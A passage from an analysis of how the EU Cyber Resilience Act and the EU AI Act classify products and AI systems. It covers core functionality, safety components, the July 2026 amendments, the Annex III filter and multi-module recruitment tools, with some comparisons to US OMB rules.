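Open-source products in the two important classes can use the default procedure. For other class I products, a manufacturer's freedom to assess compliance itself depends heavily on harmonised standards. These are technical standards that give a presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal cites them. The Journal had cited none for this Act by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). A first supporting standard has been published, as the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*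 reports, but publication alone doesn't create the presumption.

Lawmakers classed categories of products as important if an attack on them could do severe harm, either because the products perform a security function or because they could disrupt many other products or endanger their users. A particular product falls into a category only if it has that category's "core functionality", which the Act doesn't define. In non-binding guidance adopted in July 2026, the Commission described it as the main features or technical capabilities a product needs to fulfil its intended purpose. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the evidence: the product's context and conditions of use, its promotional materials and its technical documentation.

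The manufacturer writes much of that evidence, so this main-function test has the same weakness as an intended-purpose test. A manufacturer that picks the wrong procedure risks a fine, which gives it some reason to be honest. The assessment duties don't apply yet, so it is unknown how well the threat of a fine works.

### Why a listed component doesn't move the host product

Under Article 7(1), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 7 Important products with digital elements* (2024), integrating an important product "shall not in itself" subject the product that contains it to the stricter procedures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which gives technical descriptions of the categories, illustrates this with a news app that contains a browser. Browsers are in class I, but the app stays in the default class because it is for reading news.

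Operating systems are also in class I, and a great many connected products contain one. Without this provision, products would be classified by their components, and most of the market would have to go through the stricter procedures. The Commission gives the example of a smartphone, which has an operating system and often a password manager but generally belongs to neither category.

Additional functions don't change a product's class either. An operating system that comes with a calculator and a browser is still an operating system, and a router with a built-in firewall is still a router. Routers are in class I and firewalls in class II, so the router's maker can use the class I procedure even though a maker selling the firewall separately would need an outside assessment.

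The Commission also says that a product does not belong to a category merely because it can do what products in that category do. A "security information and event management" system, for example, collects security data from many sources and analyses it. Security software that can do all of this generally stays out of that category if its core functionality is something else, such as coordinating the response to an attack.

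The news app's maker must still show that the app as a whole meets the essential requirements, taking the browser's security into account where appropriate, and must exercise due diligence over components it gets from others. If it bought the browser from a firm that sells browsers for integration, that firm must put the browser through the class I procedure. But if the app's maker wrote the browser itself and never sells it separately, apparently nobody has to put it through that procedure. The app's users would then have only the maker's own assessment to rely on, even though the browser could have the same flaws as one bought from another firm.

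### Assistants, toys and browsers with AI agents

The implementing regulation entered into force on 21 December 2025 and, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out, does not amend the Act. Several of the regulation's descriptions cover products that now commonly contain AI, though most of them don't depend on it.

"Smart home general purpose virtual assistants" are in class I. They communicate over the public internet, directly or through other equipment, and process spoken or written requests in natural language. In response, they give access to other services or control connected devices in the home. An assistant can meet this description whether it runs on hand-written rules or a language model.

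The Commission includes smart speakers with a built-in assistant in class I, probably because people buy them largely for the assistant. A refrigerator with the same assistant would probably remain in the default class, because its core functionality is keeping food cold. Yet both devices might unlock the front door on request, and an attacker who took over either assistant could do much the same damage.

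The toy category is defined by features. An internet-connected toy is in class I if it has social interactive features or can track location. Social interactive features need two-way communication technology, such as a microphone, speaker, camera or keyboard. Location tracking means tracking or inferring where the toy or its user is, and sensing that a child or another toy is nearby doesn't count. A teddy bear's main function is play whether or not it can talk, but a microphone and an internet connection can move it into class I, the stricter class.

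A talking bear that sends a child's questions to a language model over the internet would therefore be in class I because of how it communicates. If the model ran entirely inside the bear, with no internet connection even through a phone, the bear would fall outside this category. This distinction makes sense for a cybersecurity law because an attacker can't reach the second bear remotely, but both bears could give a child equally bad advice.

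The description of browsers includes "browsers with AI agent integration", so adding an agent leaves a browser in class I. The Commission doesn't address the reverse case, an AI agent sold with a browser inside it. By the reasoning for the news app, that product could fall in the default class if its core functionality is carrying out tasks. A buyer might struggle to tell the two products apart, since both would open websites and fill in forms on request.

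A product's class under the Cyber Resilience Act can also affect how it is assessed if the AI Act treats it as a high-risk system. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers cybersecurity too. But if that procedure is self-assessment and the product is classed as important or critical, the Cyber Resilience Act's own procedure applies to the cybersecurity part.

### Separate sale and later updates

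OMB doesn't specify whether a paid add-on counts as a separate product or as part of the suite it extends. For cybersecurity, the Commission treats distinct modules with separate functions as standalone products if the manufacturer offers them for separate purchase, licence or subscription, according to Orrick. A password manager inside an office suite would not change the suite's class, but it would be a class I product if offered as a separate subscription.

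The Act also deals with updates that add a feature after purchase, which M-25-22 largely leaves until the next contract decision. If an update is a "substantial modification", the updated version counts as a new product and needs a new assessment. An update can qualify by changing the product's intended purpose or by raising its cybersecurity risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a new input element in an application, which the manufacturer must protect against malicious input. A drafting assistant's prompt box is an input element, so adding one to a word processor could well require a new assessment. The word processor would probably stay in the default class, so its maker could do the assessment itself.

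### A regulated component inside a larger product

The two regimes differ most in how they treat a product containing a component that would be strictly regulated on its own. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a news app does not move into a stricter class merely because it contains a browser. Under 5A002.a, a controlled radio can bring a whole car under the control, unless the radio's encryption only supports the car's main function.

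The difference follows from which rules still apply to a product that falls outside the stricter treatment. The news app must still meet the essential requirements, so its maker avoids only the tougher check. A car outside 5A002 is not controlled under that entry. Without the entry's clause on components, an exporter could attach a controlled encryption device to an exercise bike and avoid the control by shipping it as gym equipment.

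OMB's exception for common commercial products likewise exempts a product from the whole purchasing memo, but it has no equivalent of paragraph a.4 for a built-in assistant that the memo would cover if an agency bought it separately. With such a clause, whether a word processor stayed excepted would depend on what its assistant does. An assistant that answers general questions or books meetings doesn't obviously support writing documents, so it could bring the whole program under the memo. A drafting assistant does support writing documents, so the program would stay excepted, even in an office that uses the assistant to write benefit denials.

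## The EU AI Act and AI built into regulated products

The EU AI Act can treat AI inside a lift or a gas boiler as high-risk, even though no main-function test would treat either one as an AI product. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a product that EU law already regulates, or because it is such a product itself. Under Article 6(2), it can be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.

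### Dates and draft guidelines

In July 2026, lawmakers postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). One reason was a shortage of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

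If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a product model, such as a lift, before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design of the AI system doesn't change significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A lift model can stay in production for years, so builders could still be installing lifts well into the 2030s with AI that has never gone through the Act's checks.

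The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), but had not done so by early December. The guidelines won't be binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them. The draft quotes the definition of a safety component from before the July amendments, so the Commission will have to update at least that part.

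### Two conditions, and no measure of AI's share

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, the provider must intend the system as a safety component of a product covered by one of the safety laws in the Act's Annex I, or the system must itself be such a product. Second, that safety law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside organisation called a notified body helps check the product.

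The laws in Annex I cover household and professional products, including lifts, toys, gas appliances, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft. None of them covers word processors, so this route can't make a drafting assistant high-risk, however much of the writing it does.

Neither condition depends on how much of the product's work the AI does. Software that times a lift's doors may be a tiny part of its main function, carrying people between floors. Under the US encryption rules, an exporter has to decide a car's main purpose before considering the radio inside it. A lift manufacturer applying Article 6(1) does not need that step and can start with what the door software does and what happens when it goes wrong.

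AI added after a product is sold can also be high-risk. The European Commission notes that this applies to a software update, an add-on or a remote service if it meets both conditions. A lift company that adds AI door control to lifts already in use therefore still has to consider whether the AI is high-risk, even though the lifts had no AI when it sold them. Under the US purchasing memo M-25-22, by contrast, an agency might not reconsider a product until its next contract decision.

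How much of a product is AI could matter indirectly in deciding whether an AI system is a component or a product in its own right. If it is a product, the provider doesn't need to determine whether it is a safety component. The Commission treats an AI system as a product if the provider markets it independently, it has its own intended purpose and one of the Annex I laws regulates it directly. Diagnostic software that a hospital buys separately could qualify. A teddy bear that talks using a language model is harder to classify. The model looks like a component, but a regulator could treat the whole bear as an AI system and classify it as a product under toy law. The Commission's draft has no example like this.

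### Intent and failure

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunction endangers "the health and safety of persons or property".

A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks. In *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the European Commission gives the example of a camera system that detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the robot. A system that predicts when parts will wear out also has a safety function if missed maintenance could injure someone. As in other intended-purpose tests, the evidence of intent comes from the provider's own documents and sales materials.

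The second half of the definition depends on the consequences of failure, whatever the provider intended. The evidence comes from the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail and what would happen as a result. The European Commission rates the provider's control over classification as "high" for the first half and "lower" for the second. That seems right, because a provider can change a system's stated purpose by rewriting a brochure, but this doesn't change what happens when a valve stays open. The provider still has some control because it normally does the failure analysis, and an authority that wants to challenge the result needs engineers and access to the product.

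In the Commission's example of a gas appliance, an AI system optimises combustion. Its purpose is energy efficiency, so it has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that sets heating schedules from a household's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would leave the house cold or raise the bill, and neither counts as a safety risk.

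Because the category depends partly on the appliance's design, a boiler maker might take the optimiser outside it by fitting a separate cut-off that can shut down the burner whatever the AI does. If the cut-off works reliably, a failure of the AI may no longer endanger anyone. Relabelling the optimiser wouldn't have that effect, so in this case the manufacturer can avoid the rule only by making the boiler safer.

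As with the boiler, AI door control in a lift and lane assistance in a car are safety components because of the harm they can cause when they fail. Lift doors that close at the wrong moment can injure a passenger, even if the provider intended the AI only to make the lift run efficiently. A car that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision, even if the provider describes lane assistance as a feature that makes driving more pleasant.

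The Commission interprets failure broadly in an example from farming. An AI system chooses where to spray chemicals in order to use less of them. The Commission says the system may be a safety component because it might not take adequate account of people nearby. If it sprays a passer-by, it has arguably not malfunctioned, since nobody designed it to look for people. By including it, the Commission treats a missing safeguard as a kind of failure. That makes sense as safety policy, but a manufacturer could contest it based on the Act's wording.

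A music recommender in a connected toy meets neither part of the definition, because it isn't there for safety and a bad song choice hurts nobody. The same reasoning wouldn't necessarily exclude the talking bear's language model. The Commission counts serious psychological harm as harm to health, and incorrect outputs as failures. A bear that encouraged a child to do something dangerous could meet both descriptions.

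The Commission considers most AI in smart thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions to be outside the definition too. It makes exceptions for cases such as smart door locks and child locks, where a failure might endanger someone, depending on the product's design and how people can be expected to use it.

The Commission's draft sets two limits on the failure half. Endangerment means an increase in hazard, so purely financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience don't count. The failure must also be more than a theoretical possibility, but the draft gives no minimum probability. A manufacturer and an authority could therefore agree on every way a boiler can fail and still disagree about whether one of them is too remote to count.

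### What changed in July 2026

The amended Article 3(14) keeps both halves of the definition and explains the first. A component now has a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Commission had already interpreted the old text that way in its draft, so the amendment mostly turned that interpretation into law.

Lawmakers also added three paragraphs to Article 6, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

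- Article 6(1a) provides that an AI system isn't a safety component if its only use is for convenience, automation, quality control, helping users, or improving performance or the efficiency of a service, and only for aspects of these that have nothing to do with safety.
- Article 6(1b) provides that, despite this, an AI system is a safety component if its failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety".
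- Article 6(1c) concerns the second condition. A product doesn't meet that condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

### Whether the failure clause undoes the exclusion

Where the danger is to people, Article 6(1b) reverses almost all of the effect of Article 6(1a), which excludes systems used only for convenience or optimisation from being safety components. Without 6(1a), such a system could have qualified in two ways: by having a safety function, or by endangering someone if it failed. The new definition already rules out the first, because it requires an intention to prevent or mitigate risks, which a pure convenience system lacks. Article 6(1b) brings back the systems that qualify in the second way. The combustion optimiser is therefore still a safety component, and the heating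 scheduler still isn't.

An earlier draft helps explain why the law has both paragraphs. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (April 2026) set out compromise wording under which functions solely for convenience or optimisation would "not be regarded as safety functions". That would have affected only the intent half of the definition. The final 6(1a) goes further: such systems are not safety components at all. On its own, it would have excluded the combustion optimiser and the lift doors, so 6(1b) was needed to keep them covered.

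The exclusion may still have an effect where a failure would harm only property. Suppose a boiler's optimiser could fail only by damaging a pipe and flooding an empty kitchen. It is a safety component under Article 3(14), because that definition includes danger to property. Article 6(1a) then excludes it because it only optimises. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so on a literal reading it doesn't reverse that exclusion.

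A court could reach the opposite result by treating "health and safety" in 6(1b) as shorthand for the longer phrase in the definition. It might point to recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, where lawmakers described their target as systems that could harm "the health and safety of persons or property". A court might also decide that software that can flood a house isn't used "solely" for matters unrelated to safety. The literal reading still seems slightly stronger, because the regulation uses different wording in the two provisions. The gap is probably small for boilers and lifts, since few of their serious failures threaten only property.

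The verbs also differ. The test in the Commission's draft is whether a failure "could" endanger people, while 6(1b) applies if it "would". A manufacturer might argue that "would" requires a more direct link between the failure and the danger. Until the Commission finalises its guidelines or a court rules, it's unclear whether the difference matters.

The exclusion has some practical value even where Article 6(1b) cancels it. The maker of a music recommender can now cite an article of the Act instead of an example in a draft. The maker still has to consider what happens when the recommender fails, but that analysis should be short for such a product.

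### Why self-assessment doesn't remove high-risk status

EU product law includes a procedure called module A, in which the manufacturer assesses its own product. For certain toys, machines and radio equipment, a manufacturer may use module A only if it applies harmonised standards that cover the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the product. Many businesses assumed that if they used module A, their product didn't need third-party assessment, so it didn't meet the second condition and its AI wasn't high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

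The European Commission rejects that assumption and looks instead at whether the law puts the product under "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale. That scrutiny can come from a notified body or from compulsory use of harmonised standards. A manufacturer's choice between procedures doesn't change the classification. EU lawmakers had already taken this position for toys in recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation.

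The wording of Article 6(1) gives manufacturers a fair argument, since it's odd to call an assessment "required" when a company can lawfully skip it. But on their reading, two companies could sell identical toys and only one would have a high-risk system, because the other had chosen a different procedure. Recital 20 of the amending regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union, also supports the Commission's reading. It confirms that manufacturers can still use self-assessment for products containing high-risk AI where the sector's law allows it, which would make no sense if self-assessment ended the high-risk status.

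High-risk status doesn't guarantee that an outsider examines the AI. The maker of a toy with an AI safety component may be able to check its own work, provided it also checks the AI against the Act's requirements. The maker is expected to use harmonised standards for this (Recital 20), but the standards bodies are still writing most of them.

By contrast, the law treats products that can use module A without any such condition as simple and low-risk. For radio equipment, the rules depend on the type of risk. The Commission notes that a manufacturer can assess electrical and other safety risks itself without applying harmonised standards, while stricter conditions apply to some other aspects.

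A smart door lock might fall under the radio equipment law and no other law in Annex I. A fault in its AI might trap someone in a burning house, so the AI could well be a safety component under the part of the definition that covers failures. But if the law requires outside assessment of the lock solely because it uses the radio spectrum, Article 6(1c) means that the lock doesn't meet the second condition, and its AI would not be high-risk by this route.

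### Machinery and the other sectors

Annex I has two sections, and a product's section determines where its AI duties come from. For Section A products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the sector's own law. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, Article 6(1) still determines whether AI is high-risk, but most of the Act's other provisions don't apply. Lawmakers and the Commission are supposed to add equivalent requirements to the sector's law over time. Lane assistance can therefore be high-risk under the Act, but its maker's duties come from car legislation.

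The July regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, the camera system that stops an industrial robot could be high-risk AI with no AI-specific requirements to meet, though ordinary machine-safety rules would still apply.

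The European Parliament had wanted to move every sector in Section A. This had no support among the member states' governments in the Council of the European Union. The Council's presidency warned that products such as medical devices, toys and lifts would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future", and that rules would be inconsistent across sectors. One fallback option it offered governments in April was to move some sectors' laws, such as the one on machinery.

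A particular AI Act duty may also be limited for products in the sectors that stayed in Section A, where the sector's own law already protects people at least as well as that duty does. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

### The case for a narrower definition, and the objections

The Council's presidency wanted the new definition to "clearly reduce" the number of high-risk AI systems in products. In recital 7, lawmakers argued that the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked classifying systems as high-risk without good reason. The argument has some merit, because a refrigerator maker already has to comply with product safety law, and applying the full set of AI duties to software that adjusts the temperature would cost money without making anyone noticeably safer. More cases will also depend on the definition if the Commission keeps its broad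 reading of third-party assessment. Osborne Clarke expects most of the analysis under Article 6(1) to depend on whether the AI is a safety component or a regulated product.

One objection is that the amendments don't narrow the definition of a safety component much. The combustion optimiser is still a safety component, as it was before July, and the music recommender is still not one. Manufacturers now have to read a definition, an exclusion and an exception to the exclusion to reach the same answers. Companies that hoped for a large reduction may get more from Article 6(1c) and the move of machinery than from the definition.

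A more serious objection is that the new definition may miss some systems that warn or protect people. The provider's stated purpose decides the intent half of the definition, so the failure half has to cover any system whose provider describes it misleadingly. It does this well when a failure creates a danger, as with lift doors, but less well when a failure only removes a protection. Suppose a boiler's AI alerts the household to poor combustion, and the manufacturer sells it as a source of "efficiency tips". If the AI stops working, the boiler is no more dangerous than one that never had it, so the manufacturer could argue that the failure hasn't increased any hazard. But the household may have come to rely on the alerts and stopped booking inspections. The Commission's draft says that AI can endanger people when it "prevents a protective response". This might cover a household that skips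 an inspection because no alert came, but the draft has no example of a warning that fails to appear.

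## The EU AI Act and AI sold for listed uses

A smart watch can contain a high-risk AI system even if nothing about the watch is dangerous. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a watch whose AI infers from voice and heart rate whether the wearer is sad, bored or happy, then suggests ways to feel better. Emotion recognition is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it for any use on that list, unless an exemption applies.

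### One listed use is enough

Annex III covers only particular uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Under employment, for instance, it includes software for selecting staff but not software that prints payslips. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can add a use through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block.

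An AI product is on the list if its intended purpose includes a listed use, whatever its main function. The European Commission calls this "the only relevant determinant". A listed use that involves evaluating people counts whether it is the system's sole purpose or one of several. If the vendor of an office suite advertises two hundred functions for its AI assistant and one of them is ranking job applicants, that function puts the assistant on the list. Under M-25-22, the US purchasing memo, the same suite might be excepted because of functions such as page layout and mail merge.

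It is less clear how much of the suite the duties would apply to. They apply to AI systems, and the Commission describes the mood monitor as a system integrated into a watch, which suggests that the classification covers only the AI, not the whole watch. The suite's vendor could also argue that the ranking feature is a separate system from the drafting feature, even though both run on the same model. That argument would depend on whether the two are "genuinely separable", a test from the Commission's rule on split systems.

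Small technical differences can decide whether a feature is on the list. The Act counts a feature as emotion recognition only if it infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. A word processor that guessed a writer's mood from the rhythm of the keystrokes would therefore count, but one that guessed it from the words on the page would not. Employers generally couldn't use the keystroke version on staff, because the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

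Several listed uses cover only AI that evaluates "natural persons", meaning people, not companies. A tool that scores companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is off the list unless the provider also means it to score individuals. The Commission's draft guidance is not entirely consistent about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons even in their business dealings, but it also gives an example in which a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person, provided the system uses only business data. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil-society group, has warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent application, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

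Where the list refers to public authorities, it also covers contractors that act on their behalf. A firm that is only meeting its own legal obligations isn't acting on an authority's behalf. In the Commission's example, an accounting firm uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering. The firm isn't working for the police, so its software isn't high-risk under the law-enforcement heading.

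The provider has to classify the system before selling it, and a system can be high-risk even if no customer ever uses the listed function. OMB's high-impact category depends instead on what an agency does with the output. An applicant-ranking feature that nobody uses could therefore be high-risk under the EU AI Act but not high-impact under OMB's definition.

### Tools sold for almost anything

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use, including its setting and conditions, that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is by definition outside that purpose. If a vendor sells transcription software for meetings and an employer uses the transcripts to grade job candidates, the vendor's software doesn't become high-risk just because the vendor could have foreseen that use.

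That distinction is hard to draw for a general-purpose tool, since its provider can foresee nearly every use. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, broad marketing is taken to include high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. This applies in particular when the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Any exclusion has to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials, so a disclaimer fails if the sales pitch contradicts it.

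Suppose a vendor advertises a drafting assistant for "every document in every department". Personnel departments write shortlists, and the assistant will rank CVs if asked. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is a high-risk system unless the vendor excludes ranking candidates throughout its materials. The exclusion probably fails if the vendor leaves a "compare five candidates" template in the gallery.

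In paragraph 12, the Commission also counts contracts, terms of service and usage policies as evidence of a system's intended purpose, although Article 3(12) doesn't mention them. The paragraph refers to the system's capabilities too, which brings part of a capability test into what is supposed to be a test of intent.

Providers of general-purpose tools object to this. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups fear the draft would classify such tools as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks paragraph 12 effectively presumes that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that this presumption may be difficult to rebut. It also notes that many providers explicitly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. The objection is weak for those providers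 because they do intend a listed use.

Under paragraph 12 of the draft, providers are to exclude high-risk uses in their documents, but they do not have to make those uses technically impossible. BSA (2026), a software industry group, therefore overstates the requirement when it argues that the draft makes general-purpose systems high-risk if any potential high-risk use downstream "is not prevented". Changing the documents costs little, but a vendor that honestly excludes high-risk uses gives up sales to personnel departments.

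DIHK, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, wants a clearer line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and the critics have a better case on this point. The Commission treats a use as intended partly because it is foreseeable, whereas the Act uses foreseeability to describe misuse. Article 3(12) seems to require that the provider specify the intended use, so a provider could argue in court that a brochure that never mentions recruitment doesn't meet that requirement. It could also point to Article 25, which covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk only when someone changes their purpose, so lawmakers evidently expected some of these systems not to be high-risk at first.

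The Commission can reply that sellers could otherwise avoid the list by describing their products vaguely. This argument is persuasive against a vendor that uses hints to attract personnel departments, but less so against a small firm that describes its summarising tool in two lines and has never thought about recruitment.

Paragraph 12 may well lead to more clauses excluding high-risk uses than systems classified as high-risk. Even if a vendor repeats such a clause in every document, a personnel officer can still paste in forty CVs and ask for the best five.

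### The four conditions of the filter

A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter. The filter applies only to Annex III, so the maker of a gas boiler can't use it for a combustion optimiser that is a safety component. The system has to meet one of four conditions, each of which depends on the task the provider intends it to perform. The Commission's draft gives examples that meet each condition and examples that don't.

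| Intended task | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a decision and offering a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
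| A preparatory task | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The filter exempts some AI systems intended for listed uses, based on the role they play in decisions. According to Recital 53 of the Act, systems that meet the filter's conditions typically don't affect the substance of a decision, and so don't affect its outcome. There is no separate assessment of how risky the system is. Because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly.

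The EU's threshold is lower than OMB's. A score that is one of five things an official considers might not be "a principal basis" for the decision, so the use might not be high-impact in the US. The same score would probably disqualify a system from the European filter, because it bears on the substance of the decision. Unlike OMB's test, which depends on how officials use the score, the filter depends on the purpose the provider states for it.

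A drafting assistant sold to benefits offices could count as improving a completed activity when it polishes a refusal letter, but only if the caseworker has already made the decision and the changes do not alter the claimant's rights or legal position. If the assistant adds a ground for refusal that the caseworker hadn't given, it is doing more than polishing.

Summaries are harder to classify. Recital 53 gives indexing, searching, processing and linking files as examples of preparatory tasks. The Commission accepts output that is a general input to a decision but not a recommendation or an evaluation of the case. A two-page summary of a claimant's file may not recommend anything, but it concerns only that claimant, and an official may never learn of a fact it leaves out. The Commission's discussion of the filter includes no such example. On a narrow interpretation, a summary that officials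 read instead of the file probably shouldn't qualify as preparatory.

Having a human approve the output does not by itself exempt a system from being classified as high-risk. The Commission reasons that the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight can't also be grounds for exemption. Human involvement matters only as evidence of the system's task, for example whether the software checks an assessment that an official has already finished. DIHK would prefer the classification to take account of how autonomously a system works. That would reward providers for keeping people in charge, but it would also make it easier to exempt a ranking tool whose recommendations a busy recruiter nearly always accepts.

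### Profiling, self-assessment and the register

The four conditions don't exempt a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. A customs system that scores shipments by route and contents doesn't profile people, because it evaluates goods.

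In a recruitment example from the European Commission, a tool compares hiring decisions with a company's earlier ones to find inconsistencies, which could meet the condition on decision patterns. But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews. That is profiling, so the filter is unavailable, even though the people profiled are the recruiters and not the applicants. In hiring and consumer lending, the profiling rule probably excludes more systems from the filter than the details of the four conditions do, because so many of the tools exist to evaluate people.

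The provider decides for itself whether the filter applies. Before selling the system, it must write down the intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The high-risk duties then no longer apply to the provider or its customers. One of those duties requires certain deployers to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

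The July 2026 amendments left the four conditions and the bar on profiling unchanged. The Commission originally proposed dropping the duty to register exempted systems, as the compliance firm Compliance & Risks noted, but lawmakers kept it. Recital 22 of the final regulation describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

But they did shorten the entry. The amending text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, deletes points 7 and 9 from the list of information that providers must submit. Point 7 required a short summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where it was available. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, so a rejected applicant might learn that the maker of a CV tool considers it a narrow procedural aid, but not why. Authorities can still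 demand the full assessment.

A larger gap is that a provider can avoid registration and the filter assessment by deciding that its product has no listed purpose. Providers of listed high-risk systems have to register, and so do providers relying on the filter. The maker of a borderline CV tool may therefore prefer to call it a general document organiser rather than claim an exemption. Paragraph 12 limits how much a provider can gain from a vague description, but an authority would first have to notice the product.

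### When several modules count as one system

Paragraph 75 of the draft guidelines stops providers from applying the filter one module at a time. The European Commission treats modules as a single system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A module that could have been exempt alone then loses its exemption, even if, like four of the five modules in a hiring system, it only moves data around. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions, if those actions together serve a listed purpose.

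Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still use the filter if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence how a case is handled. A component that a provider puts into service independently, and that contributes nothing to the listed purpose, is outside the category altogether. In most systems, whether a function is covered will depend on where its data goes.

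Article 6 has no explicit rule on combinations, so the draft's position on them is the Commission's interpretation, and a court might not accept all of it. BSA objects that any AI system would become high-risk once another company combined it with a high-risk tool. The draft gives some basis for that concern, because the Commission says in paragraph 90 that a system that meets a filter condition is still high-risk if it is part of a larger system that materially influences a decision in a listed use.

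The filter matters only for systems that already have a listed purpose, so the maker of a general PDF reader doesn't need an exemption unless it has marketed the reader so broadly that paragraph 12 applies. The maker of a CV reader could properly claim an exemption on the day of sale, and a customer could then connect the product to another company's ranking software without telling the maker. The Commission doesn't make clear whether that configuration would change the CV reader's own classification or only create a new high-risk system around it. Leaving the CV reader's classification unchanged seems fairer, because Article 6(2) depends on what each provider intends.

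### A recruitment tool in three parts

Suppose a company sells employers a recruitment tool with three modules. A parser turns CVs into rows of a table, a summariser writes half a page about each applicant, and a ranker puts them in order. The European Commission names CV-sorting software for recruitment as a typical high-risk use, so the tool as a whole has a listed purpose.

On its own, the parser probably qualifies for the filter, because recital 53 lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The ranker does not qualify, because it evaluates applicants from their personal data, which is profiling. Whether the summariser qualifies depends on what it writes. "Seven years as a nurse, two as a ward manager" restates the CV, but "a dependable team player" is a judgement about the applicant and probably profiling.

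However, the parser's table feeds the ranker, and the recruiter sees the summary next to the rank. Under paragraph 75, all three modules form one high-risk system, and it shouldn't matter if the company names and prices them separately. This makes practical sense because a clerical error in the parser can decide the outcome. If the parser fails to recognise a foreign degree, the ranker may place the applicant near the bottom.

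If the company removes the ranker, the case is harder to decide. A recruiter who gets a table and factual summaries still has to choose. The company could argue that the remaining modules only do preparatory work, but the summaries may influence the choice if the recruiter stops opening the CVs. The company's instructions would matter because they show whether it expects recruiters to read the CVs.

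If it adds a scheduler that sends invitations after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview, the scheduler has a good chance of not being covered, because it contributes nothing to that choice and could work with any calendar. A module that finds duplicate applications is more likely to be covered. Detecting duplicates is another of recital 53's procedural tasks, but if the module deletes suspected duplicates before the ranking, it determines who gets ranked.

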